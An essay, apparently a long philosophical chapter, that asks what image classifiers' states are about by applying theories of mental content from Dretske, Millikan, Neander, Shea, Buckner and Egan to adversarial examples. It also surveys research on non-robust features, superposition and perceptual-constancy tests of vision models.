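Fred Dretske's account starts from what he called indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

A state cannot indicate something that isn't there, so Dretske added that a state *represents* whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, which makes error possible. In his later work, a state acquires this function through learning, when the brain gives it control over some behaviour because it indicated something connected with reward.

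Dretske himself noticed that it can be unclear what a detector has the function of indicating. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet can lure them up to their death. The bacteria have then misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured magnets that indicated low oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so it does not settle which function they have. Dretske proposed that a state is definitely about the more distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it. No fixed list of nearer signs would then match what the state represents.

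Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's account faces a dilemma. If indication during learning has to be perfect, the theory gives definite contents, but real animals make mistakes while they learn. If it can be imperfect, a bird's state may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the rewards do not determine which of these the state is about.

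The same dilemma arises for classifiers. A network makes many mistakes during training, so its "barn" state correlates imperfectly with barns. It also correlates imperfectly with pictures of barns, the visual pattern the network uses, and the label "barn". The label is a serious candidate for what the state is about, because training compares the output with the label and never with the barn. If the people who labelled the photographs had called every silo a barn, training would have rewarded the network for calling silos barns.

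There is still some reason to think the network's state is about barns. People chose the labels after looking at barns or pictures of them, so barns explain why some photographs have the label and others do not. Where the labels are nearly all correct, "barn" and "what people would label a barn" apply to nearly all the same photographs. But Dretske's requirement about learning is a problem for the network, because once its weights are fixed it has only one way to detect barns and will not learn another unless engineers retrain it.

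### Food or shape?

Ruth Millikan explains what a state is about by looking at what uses it. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and it is about the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers exist. In a frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. That machinery exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it could do only when there was food in front of them. The state therefore means "frog food here, now" rather than "light of a certain pattern", because light doesn't feed frogs. By the same reasoning, a toad that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake.

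Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation makes them respond to red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the kimus' state is about the absence of snorfs, and she accepts this, although living kimus may never have met a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them around a red flag.

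A classifier's output has two possible consumers. During training, the program that adjusts the weights uses the output, which serves its purpose when it matches the label. Later, the insurer uses the output, and the insurer's decisions turn out well when there is a barn on the farm. The output "barn" for the altered farmhouse is an error on both readings, because nobody would label that picture "barn" and the farm doesn't have one. In the case of the barn hidden behind the house, the output is correct as a report about the farm but wrong as a prediction of the label.

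Karen Neander instead starts from causes, and holds that a sensory state is about whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Natural selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has. A frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so its state means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

Neander adds a second clause to keep the content from being a pattern of light. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding both to small dark moving things and to the light they reflect, but it selected the response to the light *because* this was a means of responding to the things, not the other way round. The content is therefore the small dark moving thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics doubt whether this clause fits the rest of her theory.

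On Neander's account, a toad makes no mistake when it snaps at a cardboard strip, because the strip has the right shape and movement. But if an experimenter stimulates the toad's brain and causes the same state with nothing in front of the toad, the state is wrong. This suggests a way to sort attacks on a network that has learned to respond to the visible shape of barns. If someone builds a convincing façade, the network's state is accurate, since something barn-shaped is in front of the camera. If someone edits the image file, the state is wrong, since the network receives the pattern with no such shape in front of the camera. But training may have made the network sensitive to some faint pattern instead of to the shape. We would need experiments to determine whether such patterns are real features of the data.

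Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, comes closer to Millikan. He holds that in simple systems like the frog's, a state is about the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves results that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. The frog gets fed because its state correlates with flies. The correlation with dark specks helps only because the specks are usually flies. Shea points out that the scientists Neander relies on were asking how toads track *prey*. He also argues that the contents she assigns explain failure poorly. If a toad moves to a place full of small black moving things that aren't flies, it will go hungry even though, on her account, its states are accurate.

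Shea does not expect complete precision from an animal as simple as the frog, and he thinks there may be no fact about whether it represents flying insects or flying nutritious objects. He also allows that a state can misrepresent when every part of the system is working properly and only the environment is unfavorable. This description fits adversarial attacks well. Shea discusses a simple network that sorts objects into categories, and says that one of its outputs has the content "the object encountered is in category A".

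He also imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by recognising the plants. The frog's state is about water, because the success of its spawning depends on water. The same reasoning applies to the X-ray model described earlier, which relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders. If the labels recorded who was ill, the model's state could still be about Covid, even though the space would be a poor sign of the disease. So a state can be about the right thing and still be too unreliable to warrant anyone's belief.

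*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus among philosophers that none of the many proposed solutions to the toad's case is convincing. The altered farmhouse is easier, because the output is an error whether the detector's state means "barn", "barn-shaped thing" or "picture that people would label a barn". The output would avoid error only if the state were about a pattern in the image itself.

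### Learning from failed predictions

Buckner proposes that a state's content depends on how the creature's own learning would revise it. Suppose a state $N$ currently indicates a set of features $F$ in an environment $E$. Suppose also that if properly functioning error-correction learning revises $N$, then $N$ is systematically likely to come to indicate a property $F^{+}$ better in $E$. Then $F^{+}$ is the forward-looking content of $N$.

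For example, an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, finds neither, and gives more weight to quacking next time, without having to be told that the decoy wasn't a duck. If such revisions tend to make the detector's state a more reliable sign of ducks, the state was already about ducks when the decoy fooled the animal. Similarly, Buckner says that his three-year-old daughter, who called a tiger a "big kitty", already had the concept of a cat but had not yet learned to apply it correctly.

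Buckner thinks frogs do not have this kind of content, though they may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution. He quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets for ever. Toads are a little more flexible. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, discuss how toads stop responding to a dummy they have seen many times, which may save them from chasing leaves in the wind. Repetition alone might produce this effect, so it does not show that the toad has learned that the dummy is inedible. Hand-feeding provides better evidence of learning, because toads that repeatedly see a mealworm together with the experimenter's hand come to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. If that counts as correction, it seems to move the state's content towards "food" and away from "small, dark and moving".

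The barn classifier does worse than the toad on this theory. Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which a signal from outside tells the network whether its answer was right, because whoever supplies the signal has already decided what the state should be about. The classifier therefore has no forward-looking content, and by this standard the altered farmhouse is not the network's own mistake. The engineers could retrain it on altered photographs with correct labels, but then they would be the ones who had noticed the error. A network that learns by predicting its own input is a better candidate, because it can detect a failed prediction by itself. (Burge's criterion, perceptual constancy, does not require a system to detect its own errors.)

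### The stop sign detector

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider a way to avoid these questions. They imagine StopSignDetector, a network that blinks a light in response to photographs of stop signs. On what they call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view, the blink is evidence of a stop sign because the network is a reliable detector, much as smoke is evidence of fire, but the blink isn't about anything. On this view, the insurer's clerk could form warranted beliefs from a reliable network without deciding what the state of a toad's detector is about.

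Cappelen and Dever reply that the view assumes the network detects stop signs. We know only that it responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call $S$ and which is probably too complicated for anyone to grasp. The engineers trained the network on a pile of photographs with stop signs and a pile without. Training shows that most of the first pile have $S$ and most of the second lack it, but gives no good reason to expect $S$ to correlate with stop signs in new photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, so the networks must be responding to different properties, perhaps radically different ones.

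Adversarial perturbations show that $S$ and stop signs don't always occur together. Someone who has given up talk of content cannot call this misclassification, because a blink that isn't about stop signs cannot be wrong about them. On this view, the perturbation only reveals which property the network was tracking all along. Cappelen and Dever use this point against the evidence view, but they hold that the outputs of such networks do have content, which depends on external factors such as the network's causal history.

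If it were enough that $S$ *can* be present without a stop sign, the argument would prove too much. It would follow that toads have never detected prey, because Ewert's cardboard moved like a worm without being one. It would also follow that nobody has ever detected a zebra, because people recognise zebras by some pattern of activity in the eye that nobody can write down, and a well-painted mule could produce the same pattern.

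Cappelen and Dever have another reason to doubt the network. They argue that a correlation is reliable when some causal structure underlies it, and that the only causal connection we know of here runs from $S$ to the blink. They think this connection "trumps" any connection with stop signs. But the two connections need not compete. When someone photographs a real stop sign, light from the sign may give the picture property $S$, which then makes the detector blink. $S$ would be a link in the chain that starts with the sign, just as activity in the eye is a link in the chain that starts with the zebra. Their argument is much stronger when $S$ has some other source, as in the X-ray case, where part of the pattern came from differences between two collections of images.

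Engineers can also get evidence beyond the two piles by testing the network on 1,000 new photographs, chosen at random from the kind it will be used on. If its true error rate on such photographs were 0.3% or more, the probability of it making no mistakes would be at most about 5%. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that $S$ goes with stop signs in ordinary photographs, though it would be no evidence about edited ones. Defenders of the evidence view can therefore keep their claim of reliability if they specify the conditions, as reliabilists have to do anyway.

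People and detectors still differ in how easily someone can fool them and how well they can recover. Painting a mule takes effort, and a suspicious visitor can check it from the other side of the enclosure. An edited file may look normal to everybody, and the detector gets only one view. These differences matter a lot for warrant under attack, but they do not show that the detector's state is about $S$.

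Cappelen and Dever admit that their argument is not conclusive, and they suspect that a satisfactory theory of evidence and reliability would come close to being a theory of content. That seems only partly right. Anyone who relies on the blink must decide which correlations to trust and in what conditions, as Dretske had to. But a blink can be evidence of many things at once, including a stop sign, property $S$ and a road junction. Content has to be more selective, because a state can be wrong only if it is about some things and not others. So a critic who wants to say that the network itself was wrong has to appeal to the blink's content, even though the clerk can manage with treating it as evidence.

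### Mathematical contents

Frances Egan takes a position between these views. She thinks the states of a computing system do have content, but that strictly speaking this content is only mathematical. The retina, for example, computes a function that smooths the pattern of light, and its states represent the inputs and outputs of that function. Saying that they represent edges is a convenient gloss, which we use because computing the function helps an animal find edges in its surroundings.

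In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial examples against Egan. He argues that if mathematical contents explain failures, the failures should vary with the contents. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, the hand overshoots if the brain calculates too large a movement, and a larger miscalculation produces a larger overshoot. Facchin finds no such relation in classifiers. An altered image that fools one network will often fool another in the same way, even if the second has a different number of layers and different weights, so networks can make the same error while computing different numbers. He adds that researchers already knew what function these networks compute, yet adversarial examples surprised them. The explanations they have since proposed, he notes, refer to objects and how they look.

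This transfer between networks also bears on Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that two networks may be detecting radically different properties. If the same edit fools both in the same way, they probably have something in common.

It is less clear that transfer refutes Egan, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the network's answers. Two separately trained networks may likewise compute similar functions that respond alike to small edits, and that similarity would be mathematical. The researchers' surprise also does not show that mathematics could not have predicted the failures. The arithmetic described earlier, which involves many small changes adding up and no reference to barns or stop signs, shows exactly how a linear classifier fails.

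Facchin separately objects that mathematical contents are not definite enough to allow misrepresentation. Suppose a device has two inputs, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. The device computes "and" if "high" stands for "true", but "or" if "high" stands for "false". Nothing in the device makes one reading better than the other, and connecting it to more circuitry doesn't change this, because one can swap the two values throughout.

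Egan also has trouble explaining why it is an error to call the altered farmhouse a barn. She explains failures as miscalculations, but here the network calculated just as it does for any other picture. We can identify a mistake only by mentioning the farmhouse. Egan could mention it in what she calls the ecological component of an explanation, which describes the environment where computing the function is useful. Facchin doubts that this would help, because a classifier's only contact with the world is its input data. But engineers do rely on an assumption about the environment, that nobody has tampered with the pictures, and the attacker made it false. Egan can therefore explain why the output "barn" misled the clerk, though not by saying that the network's state was false.

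## A network trained only on mislabelled adversarial images

In the borrowed-pattern case, ordinary photographs of barns were assumed to contain a faint pattern that people overlook and that helps predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of assumption by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people. The network then classified ordinary images far better than chance.

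### Useful and robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They define their terms for two classes, with a label $y$ of either +1 or −1, and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

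$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature is useful in ordinary data, but the adversary can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

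Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. Its average agreement is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the adversary can shift it by only 0.1, the average stays at 0.7 or more, and the feature is robust. If the adversary can shift it by 2, the average can drop to −1.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favor either kind of feature, because both predict the label equally well on unperturbed images. The definitions do not refer to human perception, which matters only when someone decides which changes are small enough to permit.

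### The mislabelled training set

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, found a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as the target, and replaced the correct label with the target. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

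One training set used random target labels, so the visible animal or vehicle was almost unrelated to the new label. Another used a fixed rule that, for example, relabelled every cat as a deer and every deer as a dog. A network that learned from the visible animals under this rule would label ordinary cats as deer and get nearly everything wrong. The same two methods were applied to a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

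| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the last row is the most surprising, because the new network could have learned the rule from the visible animals but instead learned a good deal from the perturbations.

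Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images. Their new network scored 59% on tissue images, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on images of possible pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%.

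Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on attacked images with correct labels. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to both almost identically. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted images contained mainly the features that the first network used, and a new network given only ordinary training on them was accurate and resisted some attacks.

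That resistance was limited. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network got 42.2% of images right when an attacker could change each pixel by 3 units out of 255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8 units it got only 2.0% right, while the adversarially trained network got 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, conclude from similar results that robust features alone may not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues answer that robust features can be made up of many useful non-robust ones, so the adjusted pictures still contained non-robust features that ordinary training could pick up. Either way, the contents of the training pictures affect how easily an attacker can fool a network, even if the training method stays the same.

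### What follows about the altered image

In ordinary photographs, the pattern that makes the original network classify an image as a cat carries information about whether the image shows a cat. Otherwise, a network that learned the label "cat" from such perturbations could not have recognised ordinary cats so often. But the attacker added the pattern to a picture of a dog and could have added it to any picture, so here it carries no information about the animal shown. Similarly, smoke is normally a sign of fire, but not when it comes from a theatre's smoke machine.

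Suppose 10% of photographs show a cat, and the pattern occurs in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 57% of the photographs with the pattern show a cat. If an attacker adds the pattern to a tenth of the non-cat photographs that lack it, that share falls to 31%, and none of the photographs the attacker altered show a cat.

This result supports the case for warrant on theories that appeal to normal conditions. Burge and Graham ask whether the capacity is working as it did when it was reliable. If the network's response to the pattern was part of what made it accurate, a false "cat" label can come from the same sensitivity that produced many true ones. The result also partly answers the worry that a network may respond to a property unconnected to what it is supposed to detect, since the network trained on the mislabelled images succeeded on photographs it had never seen.

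But those photographs came from the same collections as the training images. Mouton and colleagues also tested their medical networks on images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar changes. On the tissue images, the accuracy of a network that used all the features fell from 89% to 25%. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 76%, but fell only to 46%. The pneumonia images were an exception, and the researchers altered images artificially instead of using images from other hospitals. Still, non-robust features may deserve trust only in conditions so narrow that a new compression setting falls outside them.

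These features may also mislead a network without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. In their main comparisons, a standard network was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs. When they removed the fine detail from this subset, one standard network classified 31.8% of it correctly. When they moved the fine detail to other photographs, the wrong label carried over only 0.17% of the time, so the detail seems to mislead only in combination with the rest of the picture.

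Some of that recovery is probably a selection effect. The researchers had picked photographs that the standard network got wrong, so no change to them could lower its score. Trimming 2% off the edges corrected about a third of the errors and introduced about as many new ones, as one would expect if many of the errors were near-ties. But if fine detail did cause even some of them, the network makes ordinary errors in much the same way as it makes errors under attack, and a belief based on an ordinary error can have both of Graham's grades of warrant.

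### Did the labels leak?

Eric Wallace objected that the new network was in effect copying the original one. The original network had learned from correct labels and determined which perturbation went with which target, so it could pass information about those labels to the new one. Wallace got a similar effect without perturbations. He used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those labelled pictures learned to recognise digits.

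Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the original's weights. They argued that it must be learning the original's features, and that useless features would not have helped it with ordinary photographs. As an analogy, they described a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog". Another network could learn from that wrong label that green goes with frogs, and so do better than chance on real frogs.

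Wallace is right about where the information came from, since nobody could have learned about cats from the altered pictures if the original network had not first learned from real ones. But the conclusion about the pattern requires only that the pattern predicts cats in ordinary photographs, and the reply successfully defends that claim.

Gabriel Goh pointed out a different leak. A perturbation towards "cat" might make the visible features of a dog very slightly more catlike. With random targets, the visible features are otherwise almost unrelated to the label, so the new network could learn from even a slight shift. Goh found that this could account for a small amount of accuracy. It cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features are strongly associated with the wrong class and a small perturbation cannot reverse that association. Mouton and colleagues used only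 random targets, so some of their medical result may be due to leakage.

Goh also distinguished two kinds of non-robust feature, which Buckner (2020) discusses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. An "ensemble" is a collection of signals that are of little use separately but predict the label when combined. A "containment" mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, a containment might add a measure of the shape of an animal's ears to the strength of a meaningless speckle. It predicts cats because of the ears, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by changing the speckle. It therefore fits the definition of a non-robust feature, although the speckle has nothing to do with cats.

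If attackers exploited only containments, they would never borrow a real sign of the target, and the borrowed pattern would be no different from the altered farmhouse. Engstrom and colleagues answer this possibility with the fixed-target experiment. If only containments were exploited there, the attack would have changed the speckle and left the ears alone, so the new network would have learned to associate cats' ears with the label "deer" and done badly on ordinary cats. But it scored 43.7% overall, so at least some of the features it learned were not containments.

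### Perturbations that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful information about their targets. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on such examples, it scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about as good as guessing. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result, as they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

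Crawford and colleagues call Nakkiran's kind of adversarial example "adversarial bugs" and found that they are fragile. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one. Bugs were also more common among weak attacks. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 units, about 40% of the successful examples hardly affected the other networks' outputs, compared with 0.2% at 8 units.

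The difference between a bug and a borrowed pattern may matter to warrant, even though a clerk who sees only the word "barn" cannot tell which produced it. Graham's first grade depends on the network's working in the way that made it accurate in the past. Responding to the borrowed pattern was part of that way of working, while a bug depends on a quirk of one network's weights that probably never helped it to get anything right. Someone who takes the historical theory seriously could grant warrant for the borrowed pattern and deny it for the bug. But the network performs the same calculations in both cases, so one could also say that the capacity as a whole is working normally. The theory does not specify how finely to divide a capacity, and reliabilists have much the same difficulty in describing a process.

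The insurer could catch many bugs by running each photograph through several separately trained networks and looking for disagreement. This would work less well against borrowed patterns, because the other networks are likely to have learned them too. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

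### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They trained networks to match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise, using pictures that contained either robust or non-robust features. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal states and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

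They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training and are not really useful. That is too strong if "useful" means predictive of the label, as it did for Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained to fill in missing patches may gain little from encoding a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label. The low ratio does show that the information is available only to some learners, so the pattern may depend as much on the way of learning as on cats.

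### More features than dimensions

Superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, could explain why. If a network stores three features as directions in a plane, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are 120 degrees apart, raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. The overlaps can be much smaller when there are many dimensions. They do little harm in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", even though no cat feature in the image has changed.

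*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked this overlap to adversarial examples in small artificial networks, but cautioned that it might not explain them in practice. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that vulnerability in such models more than triples as superposition forms, but calls the observations from deep networks more indirect.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could control how much features overlapped. When every class had its own dimension, they found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When there were fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and followed the pattern that the overlaps predicted. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when their features were arranged differently,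 but 98% of the time when the training data had pushed both networks towards the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim that it is necessary.

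If superposition is the main cause, an attacker does not need to add any sign of a cat. The altered picture may contain slight traces of many other things, which the network confuses with a cat because it stores them in overlapping directions. This makes it harder to explain why the mislabelled images teach a new network anything about ordinary cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode combinations of useful circuits that interfere with one another, but they did not test this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes an intermediate position, proposing that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features capture, while others respond to accidents of the dataset.

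The two explanations have similar implications for warrant. Superposition lets a network of limited size track more things, but they occasionally interfere with one another. The resulting mistakes come from the network's normal way of working, as do mistakes caused by a borrowed pattern. But if superposition is responsible, the pattern's connection with "cat" depends partly on the network and not only on the photographs.

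### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner presents artefacts, such as the change in pitch of a passing train's horn, as a third possibility that the debate over real signal and random noise has overlooked. A viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the sun was and how bright it was, even though the chain of glowing discs was not in the landscape. Buckner also describes cycling past a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura. He had no visual migraines anywhere else during his time there, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was near that forest. But the aura was not a feature of the forest, and treating the migraine would not have changed the forest itself.

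The fact that a pattern predicts well therefore does not show that it belongs to the object. Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", but the two claims predict different colours after that time. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped our sense of similarity, and that properties which helped our ancestors are a reasonable place to start.

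Evolution gave people no sense of similarity for non-robust features, so Quine's reply doesn't support trusting them, though it doesn't count decisively against them either. Quine expected mature science to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever predicts best, and Buckner points out that some birds see colour differences in plumage that most people cannot. The riddle applies quite directly to a trained network, because its training photographs fit "this pattern goes with cats" and "this pattern goes with cats in pictures collected and compressed like these" equally well, and test photographs from the same collection cannot distinguish between the two.

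One of Buckner's suggestions is triangulation, or looking for the same feature with several different methods. Experiments so far have found non-robust features across architectures, which suggests they are not a quirk of one design, but the features are much less useful under other training methods. Buckner admits that the results of triangulation are hard to interpret until researchers know which choices produce which features.

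He also suggests testing what happens when someone intervenes. It would be better to change the animal, the camera and the compression separately than to edit a photograph, because editing the faint pattern or even the ears in a photograph does not alter the cat. New photographs taken after each change would show whether it makes the pattern appear or disappear. Ilyas and colleagues worked with existing photographs, so their results do not settle which of these changes affects the pattern.

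For a reliabilist, an artefact can still support a warranted belief, because inferences from it need only be true most of the time. The insurer could rely on a pattern that one model of phone camera leaves in pictures of barns, as long as every customer uses that camera. If the insurer knows where the pattern comes from, it knows to retest the network when customers buy new phones, but if it knows only that the network has been right 97% of the time, it has no reason to expect a new phone to matter.

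## Tests of constancy and depth: do vision models track objects or image patterns?

People see a barn as the same size and colour at noon and at dusk, from near and from far, although the image changes. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. Burge thinks it separates states that are about the world from states that merely register light. If he is right, researchers can test whether a vision model tracks anything beyond the image by checking it for constancy.

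### Burge's criterion

The light that reaches an eye never fully determines its source. A small image may come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Burge considers overcoming this problem the defining task of perception, according to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Visual systems overcome it through what he calls formation principles, which are regular ways of processing an input that favour its likely causes over its unlikely ones. The animal doesn't know these principles, and its visual system doesn't represent them, any more than the solar system represents Kepler's laws.

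Constancy mechanisms produce a response that tracks a property of the object while the sensory input changes. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain why Burge thinks such a response can be accurate or inaccurate. Someone walking around a square table receives different retinal images but keeps seeing one square shape. The response is about the table's shape, so it is wrong if the table has another shape. Errors happen in abnormal conditions, when an input comes from an unlikely cause instead of its usual one. Burge is certain that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

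On this view, a network with the relevant constancies misrepresents the altered farmhouse, and we can then ask whether its state was warranted, whereas a network without any constancies has only registered some pixels. But Burge thinks visual systems represent a short list of properties, such as shape, size, colour and motion, and that recognising a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. Recognising a barn presumably does too, so the label "barn" is not a good test of constancy.

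### Objections

Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough. A mammal shivers when its core temperature drops, and a shiver without such a drop is a kind of false alarm. Burge does not count shivering as perception, because it responds to the state of the body and not to something further away. Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter. The retinal image is as real as the table, so a system that responds to one and not the other has not yet distinguished appearance from reality. They also do not think it matters that the image varies. A sphere has the same outline from every angle, but seeing a sphere is surely as much perception as seeing a cube. Burge could answer that his criterion applies to the capacity, and that people use the same capacity to see spheres and cubes, but he would still have to explain why shivering is different.

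Human constancy is incomplete, and people's judgements of size often drift towards the size in the image. Adams and Maher accept these errors, but also object that a constancy mechanism cannot adjust itself in response to them. It is like a window that somebody says should be shut, which is subject to a standard but can do nothing to meet it. They think a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is wrong, perhaps with help from others. Adult vervet monkeys may give such help by punishing infants for false alarm calls, though the evidence for this is disputed. A network with fixed weights fails this test, as it failed Buckner's, however good its constancy, although the network and the engineers who retrain it might pass together.

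The reviewer worries that Burge relies too much on vision. Salmon find their home stream partly by smell, but Burge denies that this is perception, because the fish cannot tell the direction and distance of a source without repeated sampling. The reviewer replies that salmon recognise their home water in a shifting mixture of chemicals, which looks like another kind of constancy. If so, a vision model that fails a test of size constancy may still represent something else.

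### Constancy as a test for machines

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on colour, size and shape constancy. It illustrates these with a white wall under changing light, a distant car, and a round plate seen at an angle. Its dataset, ConstancyBench, consists mostly of photographs and videos, but also includes material from classic psychology experiments and a few generated images of geometric solids.

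The models' mean accuracy was 0.723 for shape constancy, 0.588 for colour and 0.584 for size. Individual models ranged from below 0.20 to above 0.90, and the best included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points overall and 13 for size constancy, though model size explained only 28% of the variation in overall accuracy.

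Sun and colleagues ask whether these models have "functional" constancy, a genuine invariance to physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, a by-product of having seen so much data. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, because a model that has learned that plates are round can answer correctly about a tilted plate without using the picture. A model that always answers "the same" is perfectly stable without tracking anything, so a good test also needs cases in which the property itself changes.

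Changing a familiar test can sharply reduce scores. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 98% of questions about classic visual illusions correctly, but only 2% after the researchers altered the figures. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the altered figures from 23% to 51%, but lowered its score on the originals from 78% to 59%. Much of the success on the originals therefore seems to have come from memory.

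Recall is much less useful in *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), which uses rendered objects in different materials. People and models had to pick which of two candidates had the same material as a reference object. The candidates had the same shape and lighting, but either the shape or the lighting differed from the reference. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 80.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B, the best of 12 open models, scored 77.0%. The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) and worse when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%).

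This is better evidence of distal tracking than a correct answer about a plate, because the material stayed the same while the picture changed, and the wrong candidate was included to catch a model that ignores the difference. The model could still be matching image statistics that happen to stay the same when the lighting changes, and human vision may partly work that way too.

### When the picture and the scene disagree

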